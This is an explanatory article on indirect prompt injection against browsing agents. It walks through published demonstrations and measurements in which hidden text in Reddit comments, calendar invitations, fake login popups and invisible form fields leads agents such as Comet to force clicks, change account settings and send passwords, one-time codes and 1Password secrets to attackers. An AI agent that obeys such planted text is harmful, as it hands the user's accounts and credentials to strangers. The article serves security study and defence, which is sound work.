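# Stolen Logins and Forced Clicks: What Hijacked Browsing Agents Have Been Shown to Do, and What the Attacks Assume

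## How a browsing agent works and how a web page can hijack it

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts in a browser on a user's behalf. The user asks for something in ordinary language, such as a flight booking or a summary of a long page, and the agent clicks, types and submits forms until it has completed the task or failed. Some agents are built into a consumer browser or browser extension, which is then called an agentic browser. Perplexity's Comet is one example. Other agents are separate programs that control an ordinary browser through automation software.

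Web pages contain text written by strangers, and an agent can mistake some of it for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by planting text in content that an agent will read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Two harms recur in the research. The first is credential exfiltration, in which a credential (a password, one-time code, key, access token or anything else that proves identity to a service) reaches someone the user did not intend to have it. The second is a forced click, which is any action that the agent takes because of planted content and that the user's task did not call for.

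### From page to click and back

A browsing agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. In most agents, including the one that *WebFovea* (2026) describes, the model controls the browser only through surrounding code, called the harness. The harness shows the page to the model, interprets the model's reply, performs the action in the browser and sends the model the result.

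*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes two ways of showing a page to a model. In the first, the harness converts the page to text, using either the DOM (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page) or the accessibility tree (a leaner version that screen readers use). It numbers each element, and the model picks a button or field by its number. In the second, the harness sends a screenshot, and the model replies with the screen coordinates to click or type at. Some agents combine the two. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the loop ends when the task is complete, when the agent can make no more progress, or when it decides to stop.

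Suppose a user asks an agent to order a large margherita from a local pizzeria. The user types the request into a chat window beside the browser. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) presents a research framework, BrowserGym, with the same layout. The harness sends the model the request and the pizzeria's front page, where the link to the menu is numbered, say, 12. The model replies with a click on element 12, and the harness performs it. The next page is the menu, with prices and a few customer reviews under each pizza. The model chooses the button that adds a margherita to the basket. At the checkout, the delivery address and card are already filled in because the user signed in to the site last month and never signed out. One more click places the order. The model receives the confirmation page, writes the user a one-line report and stops.

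At each step, the model receives more than the current page. *WebFovea*'s agent, for example, sends the model the full text history of its earlier thoughts and actions and the five most recent screenshots. An agent needs such a record to complete a task with several steps, such as a purchase. But the record also means that what the agent saw on one site is still available to the model when the agent reaches the next.

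### Why planted text can steer the agent

On the menu page, the model received the harness's standing instructions, the user's request, and the reviews as a single input. Neither the user nor the pizzeria wrote the reviews. A model usually infers from the wording that a complaint about soggy crust is information and the request for a margherita is the task. But the structure of the input doesn't guarantee this, and an attacker who can post a review can write one that looks like part of the task.

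Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first account of this attack and named it "indirect prompt injection". Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model, for instance to get round its content rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches outside documents for its model, someone who never uses the application can influence the model through those documents. They compared processing fetched text to running arbitrary code. They tested the attack on their own test applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat could read the page on screen through a sidebar in the Edge browser, and they found that text on the page could influence the model even when that text was invisible to the user. The attacker needed little technical skill and almost no control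 over the model.

Most systems in early 2023 could only produce text, so much of the harm that Greshake and colleagues described depended on the user's actions. For example, a manipulated chatbot might persuade someone to reveal a password. They also described assistants that would read a message, fetch private data and send it off with no person involved, but only as a future possibility. Browsing agents can now take actions themselves.

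In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that attempts to make language models separate instructions from data all lay the distinction over a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". These attempts include detectors for injected text, training that teaches models to rank instructions above anything in the data, and labels that mark the data. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that someone enters in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, since even the labels are part of its input. The NCSC's argument is about whether protection can be guaranteed, not how often a given model follows planted text, which has to be measured.

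Some products have not even used labels. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, the maker of a competing browser, reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request. They recommended separating the two, and added that whatever the model produces after reading an untrusted page is still potentially unsafe. Comet's maker, Perplexity (2026), takes a similar view of the general problem. In response to a US government request for information, it wrote that agents change core assumptions about the separation of code and data.

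### Signed-in sessions and the line between sites

Planted text is much more dangerous when the agent is signed in to websites as the user, as it often is. When someone signs in, the server commonly stores a random identifier in the browser, in a small piece of data called a cookie. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) describes how the browser sends this identifier back with later requests and the server uses it to look up the user's session. During a signed-in session, the site therefore treats every request as coming from the user, even if the agent sent it. This is why the pizzeria accepted the agent's order, and a bank would accept a transfer in the same way unless it required further proof. An attacker who can steer an agent inside such a session may therefore not need the user's password.

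A browser's main defence against hostile pages open alongside valuable ones is the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), its host name and its port, a number that identifies the service on the host. Two addresses share an origin only if all three match, so the http and https versions of one site count as different origins. Content from one origin generally may not read information from another, but it may send information there, because blocking all such requests would also stop people from following links. If a bank is open in one tab and an attacker's page in the next, the attacker's scripts can send requests to the bank but cannot see the account balance.

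An agent can read pages from other sites, which an attacker's page cannot do by itself. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers and found that all seven agents could see pages as the signed-in user sees them. In the mode where ChatGPT Atlas's agent acts by itself, it could do this only after the user had switched it to a logged-in state.

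Suppose the user ordering pizza mentions a discount code somewhere in the mailbox, and the agent opens several messages to find it. With the contents of those messages now in its history, the agent goes to the pizzeria's site and types into a form. The browser blocks none of this, because no script on the pizzeria's page has touched the mailbox. The agent read one site and wrote to another, as a person with two tabs open might. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, argue that the difference is authorisation. The same-origin policy was never meant to stop a person from knowingly copying text between sites, but it does exist to prevent data from moving between them when nobody chose the transfer, which is what can happen when software moves it.

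Planted text on the second site can set off such a transfer. The attacker may own that site or may only be able to post a comment on it. Wang and colleagues contrast this with cross-site scripting, an older attack in which the attacker must get a script into the page that holds the secret. With an agent in between, the secret can leak even if the site that holds it has no flaws. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that where an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. Products differ widely in how much they let the agent read.

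### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", a term much older than browsing agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

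Hardy found no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, users could have sent output to the billing file only if they had the right to write there.

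*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) applies the analysis to browsing agents. The agent acts with the authority of the user's signed-in session, but the page it is reading tells it which button to press or which address to enter. Nothing checks whether that authority should be used to follow the page's instructions. Websites already defend against a simpler, related attack called cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the user's browser send a request to another site with the user's cookies attached. They usually accept only requests that come from the site's own form. Hossen observes that this does little against a hijacked agent, because the agent opens the real form and submits it.

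Hardy's compiler took a file name from outside, but its own code determined what it did with the file. A browsing agent is more vulnerable in this respect, because a web page can supply the action as well as its object. The NCSC therefore recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

### What counts as hijacked

An agent is hijacked when it pursues an attacker's goal because of content it read. The US standards agency NIST first described agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, but about a year later it treated the two terms as synonyms. In an injection, the attacker plants text in the page, and the agent is hijacked only if it then acts on that text. The distinction is useful because many injections fail.

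A hijacked agent's software may be working as designed. Hossen assumes an attacker who can write text on one page that the agent reads and link to pages that any visitor could open, but who cannot alter the user's task, the model, the browser or the network, and has no session in the user's account. Someone who controlled the browser or had such a session would already have broken in and would not need an injection. NIST (2026) likewise lists hijacking separately from backdoor attacks, in which someone has tampered with the model beforehand. A hijacking can still lead to compromised software, since the agent might download and run malicious code.

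Phishing deceives a person. In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application with a genuine service and lures a signed-in user into pressing "approve" on the service's own permission screen. A hijacked agent in the same session can press the button instead, and the user may never see the screen. Hijacking and phishing can also occur together, as with the 2023 chatbot that an attacker steers to trick its user into revealing a password.

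Agents also do unwanted things when there is no attacker. The model may invent a step, or the click may land on something other than what the model chose. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a page for its user, includes the contents of another site embedded in that page, and types the result into a form, which moves data between origins without any planted text. A bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of hijacking unless the experimenter also runs the same task on a clean page. Hossen made this comparison. Planted text led agents to approve access or register an outside address for account data in all 73 undefended runs, while agents attempted neither in 92 runs with harmless text. However, 72 of those 92 runs used a page with no link to the approval screen, so the agent had little opportunity to go wrong. The other 20 are better evidence that the planted text made the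 difference, because they kept the link to the settings page where the agent could have registered an address.

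## One study of both harms, and the four conditions it relies on

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, produced both forced clicks and leaked passwords with a single browsing agent. They presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. They state openly what their attack needs, so the study helps show what attacks of this kind need in general.

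The agent was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct running in the research framework BrowserGym. The model is small and dates from 2024, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. BrowserGym gave the model each page as an accessibility tree, with a list of permitted actions.

Johnson and colleagues had access to the model's weights and used an automated search to find strings that made the model reply with a command the researchers chose. The strings were meaningless to a human reader.

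### Five websites and 200 instructions

The researchers picked a target action on each of five real websites. Three were clicks on a blog link below an online number game, a banner advertisement on a tour company's site, and the Twitter link of Norway's mission to the United Nations. On chess.com, the agent was meant to declare its task infeasible, and on Google Translate, to close the tab. All five are forced clicks in the broad sense, because the user's task called for none of them. A site could also plant the string itself. Johnson and colleagues suggest that chess.com might use one to stop players from cheating with an agent.

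An attacker rarely knows what a visitor will ask an agent to do, so the researchers looked for one string per site that would work for any instruction. They searched with 25 instructions and tested with 200 others, counting a success when the model's reply contained a valid command for the target action. The lowest success rate was 83%, on the site where the target was the banner advertisement. With 200 trials, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) is about 77% to 88%.

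These rates describe single replies. The researchers inserted the string into the page's text, gave the model the resulting prompt and scored its reply. A longer task might show the agent the same page several times, giving the attack several chances to succeed. Johnson and colleagues report no click rate for the same 200 instructions on unaltered pages, but this omission matters less than it would in other studies, since few instructions would lead an agent to click one particular banner. Their demonstration website also shows the agent's original action beside the hijacked one for several instructions on each site.

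The attack was more likely to fail when the user's request pointed to one obvious action, such as following the tour company on Twitter, because the model was more likely to carry out that request. In other failures, the model began to reason about the goal, as BrowserGym's standing instructions suggest, and never produced the attacker's command. The success rate therefore depends partly on the mix of requests, and a test set with a larger share of specific requests would probably have given a lower figure.

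### Eleven login pages

For credential exfiltration, Johnson and colleagues imagined a malicious browser extension that adds a string to every login page the user visits. The string would make an agent logging in send the username and password to an outside party. To simulate the extension, they copied real login pages and added a dialog box to each. They used eight pages from forums and social media sites to find a single string, then tested it on eleven others.

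Both the username and the password leaked on 3 of the 11 test pages, and at least one of the two leaked on 6. The string had caused a leak on 7 of the 8 pages used in the search, so it seems to be less effective on unfamiliar pages.

Eleven pages are too few to pin down a rate. The Wilson interval, which copes well with small samples, shows how wide the uncertainty is. For a success rate p in n trials, its limits are

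(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in 11 give 0.33 ± 0.23, or roughly 10% to 57%. Six in 11 give 0.53 ± 0.25, or roughly 28% to 79%. The result for full logins is thus compatible with a string that works on one page in ten and with one that works on more than half. Even these intervals are optimistic, because they treat the eleven pages as a random draw from the login pages an agent might meet. They also say nothing about how a different string or a different model would have done.

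The lower count is the safer measure of credential exfiltration, because a username does not prove anyone's identity and many sites display usernames publicly. Johnson and colleagues do not report which item leaked on the three pages where only one did, so the number of pages that leaked a real credential is between three and six. They considered this attack serious enough to leave it off their public demonstration website.

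### What the attacker needed

Johnson and colleagues list three limits on the technique. First, the attacker must control some part of the page that the agent will read. Second, the strings work only on the model or models for which the attacker found them. When the researchers tried their click strings on two other small models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the attack failed, though they cite earlier work in which such strings did transfer. Third, the attacker must know the format in which the agent issues commands, because BrowserGym ignores a reply it cannot parse. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a closed product that keeps its model secret and regularly changes its command format would be harder to attack this way.

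These strings require the attacker to know the model, but other attacks on login do not. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker who knew neither the user's task nor the model, and reported an average success rate of 86%. The tests used cloned pages and agents that already held the sensitive data.

The login scenario also requires a malicious extension, so it assumes the attacker already has a lot of access before the agent reads anything. An attacker with such an extension may not need the agent at all.

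The researchers changed their view of defences between versions. In the July 2025 preprint, *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, they called for cleaning up input and hardening the agent's standing instructions. By November they considered such measures ineffective against machine-generated strings, arguing that vendors had designed them to catch text written by people. They did not test any defence in this study, so their argument relies on other people's experiments.

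### Four conditions

The placement condition is that the attacker can put content on a part of the page the agent will read. In the pizzeria example, anyone who could post a review met this condition. In the experiment, the researchers met it by inserting the string themselves, so they did not have to get an advertisement past an ad broker or an extension past an app store.

The other two limits concern the obedience condition, which is that the agent acts on the content. One is that a string made for one model may not work on another. The other is the command format, because the agent can't act until its harness recognises a command in the model's reply.

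Johnson and colleagues' login test works only if the agent holds, or can reach, the secret or signed-in session that the attacker wants. They do not list this access condition among their limits or explain how their agent came to have a password. Some forced clicks, such as a click on a banner, need no account. But Johnson and colleagues also imagine a second string, on Twitter itself, that would make each agent arriving from the Norwegian page press "follow". That would work only if the agent were signed in to Twitter.

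The completion condition is that nothing stops the action between the agent's decision and its effect. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* describes how the framework translates a command into code and executes it, with no step for the user to approve it. Its developers built the framework for research and say it is not a consumer product. A consumer product might ask the user before submitting a form, or refuse to visit certain sites. Johnson and colleagues accept that such restrictions reduce the risk but expect the market to push vendors towards agents with more freedom.

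Security writers had already divided the problem along similar lines. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extended the idea. Under this rule, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises the agent, it may combine at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to communicate externally or change state (by placing an order, for instance). Willison welcomed the extension in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), because the trifecta covered only data theft, and hijacked agents can do other kinds of damage.

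Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that manages a user's email. A spam message can get it to forward the contents of the inbox to an attacker. The designer can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes placement; by keeping it away from real private data, which removes access; or by having a person check each draft, which removes completion.

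Neither framework includes obedience as a condition. Both assume that planted text may succeed, which is sensible for a designer who can't reliably prevent it. But Johnson and colleagues measured obedience, so a reader interpreting their results has to consider it separately. The banner advertisement also shows a gap in Meta's rule. An agent that reads anything and clicks anything, but has no access to private data, complies with the rule, and Meta expects an injection there to have no meaningful impact. Yet an advertiser who pays for each click could lose money. Meta does say that the rule is aimed at the most serious consequences.

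### From a success rate to a chance of harm

Suppose that harm occurs in a browsing task exactly when all four conditions hold. Its probability is then

P(harm) = P(placement) × P(obedience | placement) × P(access | placement, obedience) × P(completion | placement, obedience, access),

where the vertical bar means "given". The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require the conditions to be independent. Often they are not. An agent that reads strangers' comments on a social network, for example, is probably signed in to that network, so access is more likely given placement than it is in general. The factors can also come in a different order, as long as each is conditional on those before it.

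Johnson and colleagues arranged for nearly every condition except the agent's obedience to hold in every run, which set those factors to one.

| Condition | Click test | Login test |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Set to one: the researchers put the string in every page | Set to one: a dialog box on every page stood in for a malicious extension |
| Obedience | Measured: at least 83% of 200 instructions on each site | Measured: both items leaked on 3 of 11 pages, at least one on 6 |
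| Access | Not needed: none of the five target actions required a secret or an account | Apparently set to one: the attack presupposes an agent that holds the username and password |
| Completion | Set to one: BrowserGym runs any valid command | Set to one: the framework has no approval step |

The 83% attack success rate is the chance that this agent issues the attacker's command when it is already looking at a page with a string made for its model. The experiment did not measure how often an agent would reach such a page, so the rate is not a probability of harm in use.

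Setting the other factors to one is a reasonable way to isolate the remaining factor, and other researchers do it openly. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters put the secret directly in the model's input, and calls the set-up "intentionally attacker-favorable". *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports exposure separately from success. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model, but the run met neither the full nor the partial criterion for success.

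*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) goes further and multiplies the attack success rate by the probability of delivery and the probability that the user continues the conversation. It studies a model that someone tampered with beforehand, not an agent hijacked in the usual sense, but the same calculation applies. The paper treats the figures for fully cooperative users as an upper bound. Lowering the probability of continuing from 1 to 0.5 reduced the expected leak over five turns from about 7.8 items of data to about 2.6.

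Since no factor can exceed one, the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. Risk assessments sometimes get this wrong. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* criticises a table in a widely used American guide for assigning some losses a higher likelihood than the attacks that would cause them.

An invented example shows how much the other factors matter. Suppose one task in 1,000 takes the agent to a page with a working string, the agent obeys 83% of the time, and a confirmation prompt stops half of the resulting clicks. The target is an advertisement, so access is 1. The chance of a forced click in a given task is 0.001 × 0.83 × 1 × 0.5, or about 1 in 2,400. Over 1,000 independent tasks, however, the chance of at least one forced click is 1 − (1 − 0.000415)^1000, or about 34%. An attack with a high success rate in the laboratory can therefore pose a small risk per task that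 still adds up over many tasks.

The obedience factor does not carry over automatically to other settings either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity defined by the test's assumptions, including what counts as success and the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, but the point applies equally here. The login result rises from 27% to 55% when success requires either item instead of both. The click result assumes an attacker with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and the same strings failed on two other models. An attacker can also plant instructions in ordinary English, which requires no weights, but how often current models follow them must be measured separately.

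NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the FAIR Institute criticises, describes risk as typically a function of both how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. Johnson and colleagues' agent clicked the banner far more reliably than it gave up a full login. But an unwanted visit to an advertiser's page may do the user no harm, while one stolen password can give an attacker the whole account.

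## Credential exfiltration: what counts and what has been shown

Suppose the pizzeria's customer also lets the agent use their mailbox and online bank. A hijacked agent could type the bank password into a fake bank page, find a sign-in code in the mailbox and post it where the attacker can read it, or change the mailbox's recovery address to the attacker's. All three are credential exfiltration. The agent could also transfer money while the user is signed in to the bank, but that is not credential exfiltration, because the attacker never gets anything that proves the user's identity.

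### Four cases

In form entry, the agent types a password into a form that the attacker controls. The agent may get the password from the user or from a password manager. This is ordinary phishing with the agent in the person's place, and it requires no signed-in session.

In a read-and-send attack, the agent opens a page where the user is signed in, reads a secret and sends it to the attacker. The secret might be a password in a vault, a code in an email or a key in a file. The attack can work even if the user's task doesn't involve a login and the user never told the agent the secret.

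In an account change, the agent alters the settings of an account or password manager so that the attacker can get in. It might set a password the attacker chose, or tell the service to send recovery codes to the attacker's address. This meets the definition even though no existing secret has to leave the browser, because the attacker ends up with a working credential.

In session misuse, the agent acts inside a signed-in session without sending the attacker any credentials, so the attacker loses access once the agent stops. The damage can still be as great as with stolen credentials. A fraudulent bank transfer costs the user the same amount whether or not the attacker had the password, and changing the password afterwards doesn't reverse the transfer.

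Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, exploited weak isolation between sites in several agentic browsers. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks that worked much like cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, with results ranging from spreading false information to leaking data across sites. Request forgery is the older form of session misuse, in which the attacker triggers an action in the user's session without learning the password.

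Some stolen data is private without being a credential. *Mind the Web* (2025) demonstrates the theft of both credentials and other private data. In one demonstration, an agent called Do Browser exposed a user's Facebook credentials. In another, the researchers asked the agent Browser Use for a summary, and planted text led it to send them the computer's hosts file, which matches host names to network addresses and can't be used to sign in to anything.

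A single attack can combine several cases, and its intermediate steps are often forced clicks. For example, an agent that opens a mailbox the user didn't ask it to open has made a forced click, even if it finds no code there.

### What passkeys and short-lived codes change

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The service keeps the public key, while the user's device or password manager keeps the private key and uses it to sign a random challenge from the service. The browser offers a passkey only to the site that registered it, so a look-alike site can't get a usable signature.

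A short-lived code is an ordinary secret that anyone can copy, but it expires within seconds or minutes and usually works only once. Services use such codes alongside a password or instead of one.

| Case | With a passkey | With a short-lived code |
|---|---|---|
| Form entry | The agent has no password to type, though the form can still ask for a card number or another secret | A stolen password is not enough, unless the agent also obtains and enters the current code |
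| Read-and-send | The passkey is not on any page for the agent to read, but other secrets may be | The attacker must use the code before it expires |
| Account change | Helps if the service demands a fresh passkey check before the change | Helps if the service demands a fresh code, or if the attacker needs one to sign in afterwards |
| Session misuse | No effect unless the service checks again before the action | No effect unless the service checks again before the action |

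Passkeys therefore protect best against form entry and least against session misuse, which starts after the user has signed in. For account changes and transfers, the important protection is a fresh identity check, and its value depends on whether the agent can complete it without the user. An agent that can read the user's mailbox can enter an emailed code itself, but it can't supply a fingerprint.

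Many services also let people who lose their passkey sign in with an older method, such as a password or an emailed code. An attacker can target that method instead, so an account is only as secure as the weakest sign-in method it accepts.

### A one-time code from a signed-in mailbox

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated a read-and-send attack on Perplexity's Comet in which the secret was a short-lived code. The user, who was signed in to Gmail and Perplexity, opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. A comment on the post contained hidden instructions.

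After the user clicked the summary button, Comet acted without further input. It looked up the email address on the Perplexity account, requested a sign-in code, and read the code in Gmail. It then posted the address and code as a reply to the Reddit comment, which gave the attacker what was needed to take over the account.

The code did not exist when the attack began. Its short life offered little protection because the agent caused Perplexity to send it, so the attacker could be ready to use it. There was also no password to steal. The demonstration relied on mailbox access, which is usually enough to get into the accounts that depend on that mailbox.

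Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first attempt to fix it, but a retest the next day showed the fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested the problem was gone, and Brave published a week later. Brave then added a note saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again. Brave had a commercial interest because it was building its own browsing agent, and it had examined Comet for comparison.

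### A password manager, emptied and then taken over

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two attacks on Comet with a more valuable target, the password manager 1Password. Zenity sells security products for AI agents. Its researchers chose the target because Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025 that brought 1Password's browser extension into Comet.

In both attacks, the user asked Comet to handle a calendar invitation whose description contained instructions from the attacker. The user had installed and unlocked the 1Password extension. In the configuration Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website, so Comet could open the vault without knowing its password.

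The first was a read-and-send attack, in which Comet opened an entry in the vault, revealed the username and password, and sent them to a server the researchers controlled. It then told the user it had dealt with the meeting.

The second attack combined an account change with another theft. Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires the account's email address, its password and a Secret Key, a long code created on the user's own device. Comet changed the password to one the attacker had chosen, using the extension to fill in the old one. It then collected the email address and Secret Key and sent them to the attacker, who could now use all three to get every login, note and recovery code in the vault.

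Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack. The user has to ask Comet to deal with the invitation, but doesn't have to click anything after that.

Zenity Labs notes that multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from signing in even with the new password. Single sign-on, in which an employer's system handles the login, would have stopped the password change, because an administrator would have had to approve it. Neither safeguard would have stopped Comet from reading entries in a vault that was already open.

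Zenity reported the attacks to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product, since nobody had broken its encryption or its login. That fits a confused deputy attack, in which each part works as designed. 1Password still published an advisory and added protections in January 2026. Users can now turn off the automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills in a password. Zenity says the two settings together would have prevented the attack, but both were optional, and the defaults had not changed when Zenity published its findings.

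Perplexity acknowledged the report in December and responded with three changes in February 2026. It improved its detection of planted instructions, tightened the agent's confirmation requirements for sensitive actions, and let users list sites that the agent may not enter. Zenity considers the list the strongest of these measures because it works regardless of what the agent has read, but users had to fill it in themselves.

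### What six agents took in the "BioShocking" test

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published BioShocking, a test of five agentic browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user asked each agent to play a puzzle game on a web page. The browser was signed in to a GitHub code repository belonging to the user's employer, and the last step of the game led to a page there. All six agents copied login details from that page and gave them to the attacker.

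Press accounts differ on what the agents took. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, describes it as sensitive data "such as saved passwords, session cookies, or private tokens". LayerX's post describes only a username and password for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, which the agents copied from a plain text file that the researchers had created for the test. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* reports this correctly and adds that the file was harmless.

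Stealing saved passwords would take more than reading a page, because a browser keeps them in protected storage and no web page displays them. A file in a repository is page content, so any agent that can open the page can read it. BioShocking is therefore another case of read-and-send. It shows that an agent may copy a secret left in a readable place, not that a web page can extract passwords from the browser's store. LayerX does warn that the game could have directed the agent to any site where the browser was signed in.

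LayerX reported the problem to the six vendors between 20 October 2025 and 26 January 2026, so the results apply to versions that were at least five months old when the post appeared. LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied.

LayerX, which the internet company Akamai has acquired, sells browser security to companies, including protection for AI browsers, so it benefits from alarming results. Its account of the vendors' responses is one-sided, though OpenAI's fix suggests that at least one vendor considered the problem real.

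Brave, Zenity and LayerX each showed that an attack was possible on a product that people could install. None said how many attempts it took or how many failed. Success rates come from controlled experiments, which use less realistic agents.

### Measured rates, from EIA to LoginTrap

Liao, Mo and colleagues (2025) reported an early measurement in *EIA*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They described it as the first study of the privacy risks that general-purpose web agents face on hostile pages. Their attacker controlled part of a genuine website, either as a dishonest developer or by tampering with code that an honest developer had used. The attacker added an invisible input field, and the agent typed into it the information meant for the real one.

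The agent was SeeAct, a research system, running on one of three models. Liao and colleagues took 177 single steps, each involving personal information such as a name or an email address, from recorded tasks on real websites. With OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best version of the attack captured the information in 70% of steps. The rate depended heavily on where the field was on the page. The same method and model succeeded in 38% of steps on average, and in only 4% at the least favourable position.

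They also tried to obtain the user's whole request, which can reveal far more than one field, including the dates, route and purpose of a journey. This never worked while the planted element was fully invisible, because SeeAct chose its next action from a screenshot. When they made the element faintly visible, the attack succeeded in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V and in none with the other two models.

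EIA targets personal data more than credentials, and it was tested only with made-up data on offline copies of web pages. The weakest of the three models was also the hardest to exploit, partly because it often failed at the task. Without any attack, it performed only 10% of the steps correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-4V. Liao and colleagues wrote that web agents were not yet ready for real use and that the attack was no immediate threat. Brave's demonstration on Comet came a few months after the conference.

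LoginTrap, from August 2026, tested a complete attack on logins. Guo and colleagues cloned 80 pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service websites, and added a popup to each that made signing in seem necessary to continue. The popup led to a fake login page. They gave the agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on these pages, such as finding or comparing information.

The researchers tested four models with the agent framework Browser-Use: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents entered the false login path in 93% of runs and gave up secrets there in 86%, so an agent that opened the false login page filled in the form more than nine times in ten. GPT-4o and DeepSeek opened the page without giving up secrets more often than the other two. The logs include half-completed forms, runs that ended early and agents that went back to the user's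 task.

The researchers also counted how many pages obtained a secret at least once in nine attempts, running three tasks three times each on every page. With Browser-Use, all 80 pages did, whichever model was used. An attacker whose page gets many visits can therefore succeed even when the model often fails to finish the form.

The result also held when Guo and colleagues kept GPT-4o and compared three agent frameworks. The average success rate was 79%, ranging from 68% to 89%. One framework, Skyvern, has a separate component that checks progress. The researchers suggest that this may even have helped the attack, because such a system keeps following a plan once it has accepted the false login as part of it.

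These rates are high, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The secrets were synthetic, and the researchers had given them to the agent as background to its task. A user who wants a price comparison has little reason to supply a password with the request. The placement condition also held in every run. LoginTrap tests whether an agent will enter a secret it already has into a form, not whether it could have obtained the secret from a mailbox or a vault.

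Guo and colleagues recorded a success when the agent entered the secret in the fake form, whether or not it then submitted the form. This is a sensible criterion on a page that an attacker controls, because a script can read a field before anyone presses the button.

The four models were not recent by August 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. LoginTrap's rate is also not comparable with that of Johnson, Pham and Le, whose planted string obtained full logins on 3 of 11 pages. Their agent was already on a login page, and the string had to change where the agent sent the password. LoginTrap's popup had to make an unnecessary login look necessary, and the attacker owned the page that followed.

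### Leaks without planted instructions

An agent can also give a password to the wrong party without being instructed to do anything unusual, if it mistakes a fraudulent form for a genuine one and fills it in. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested this with websites that requested data in thirty different ways but contained no prompt injections, hidden text or manipulative design. The researchers tried twelve recent models in three agent frameworks and found that such sites could obtain sensitive data even from leading models explicitly instructed not to share it.

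By the definition used here, this is credential exfiltration whenever the data includes a credential, because the definition depends on who received the credential and whether the user intended it, not on how the page brought this about. But the agent is not necessarily hijacked. It may still be pursuing the user's goal and be wrong only about who is asking. LoginTrap did hijack agents, because its popup made them sign in when their task did not call for it. The distinction matters for defenses because a filter that looks for planted instructions will find none in an honest-looking form. The ICML researchers found that classifiers meant to catch harmful content had difficulty with their sites.

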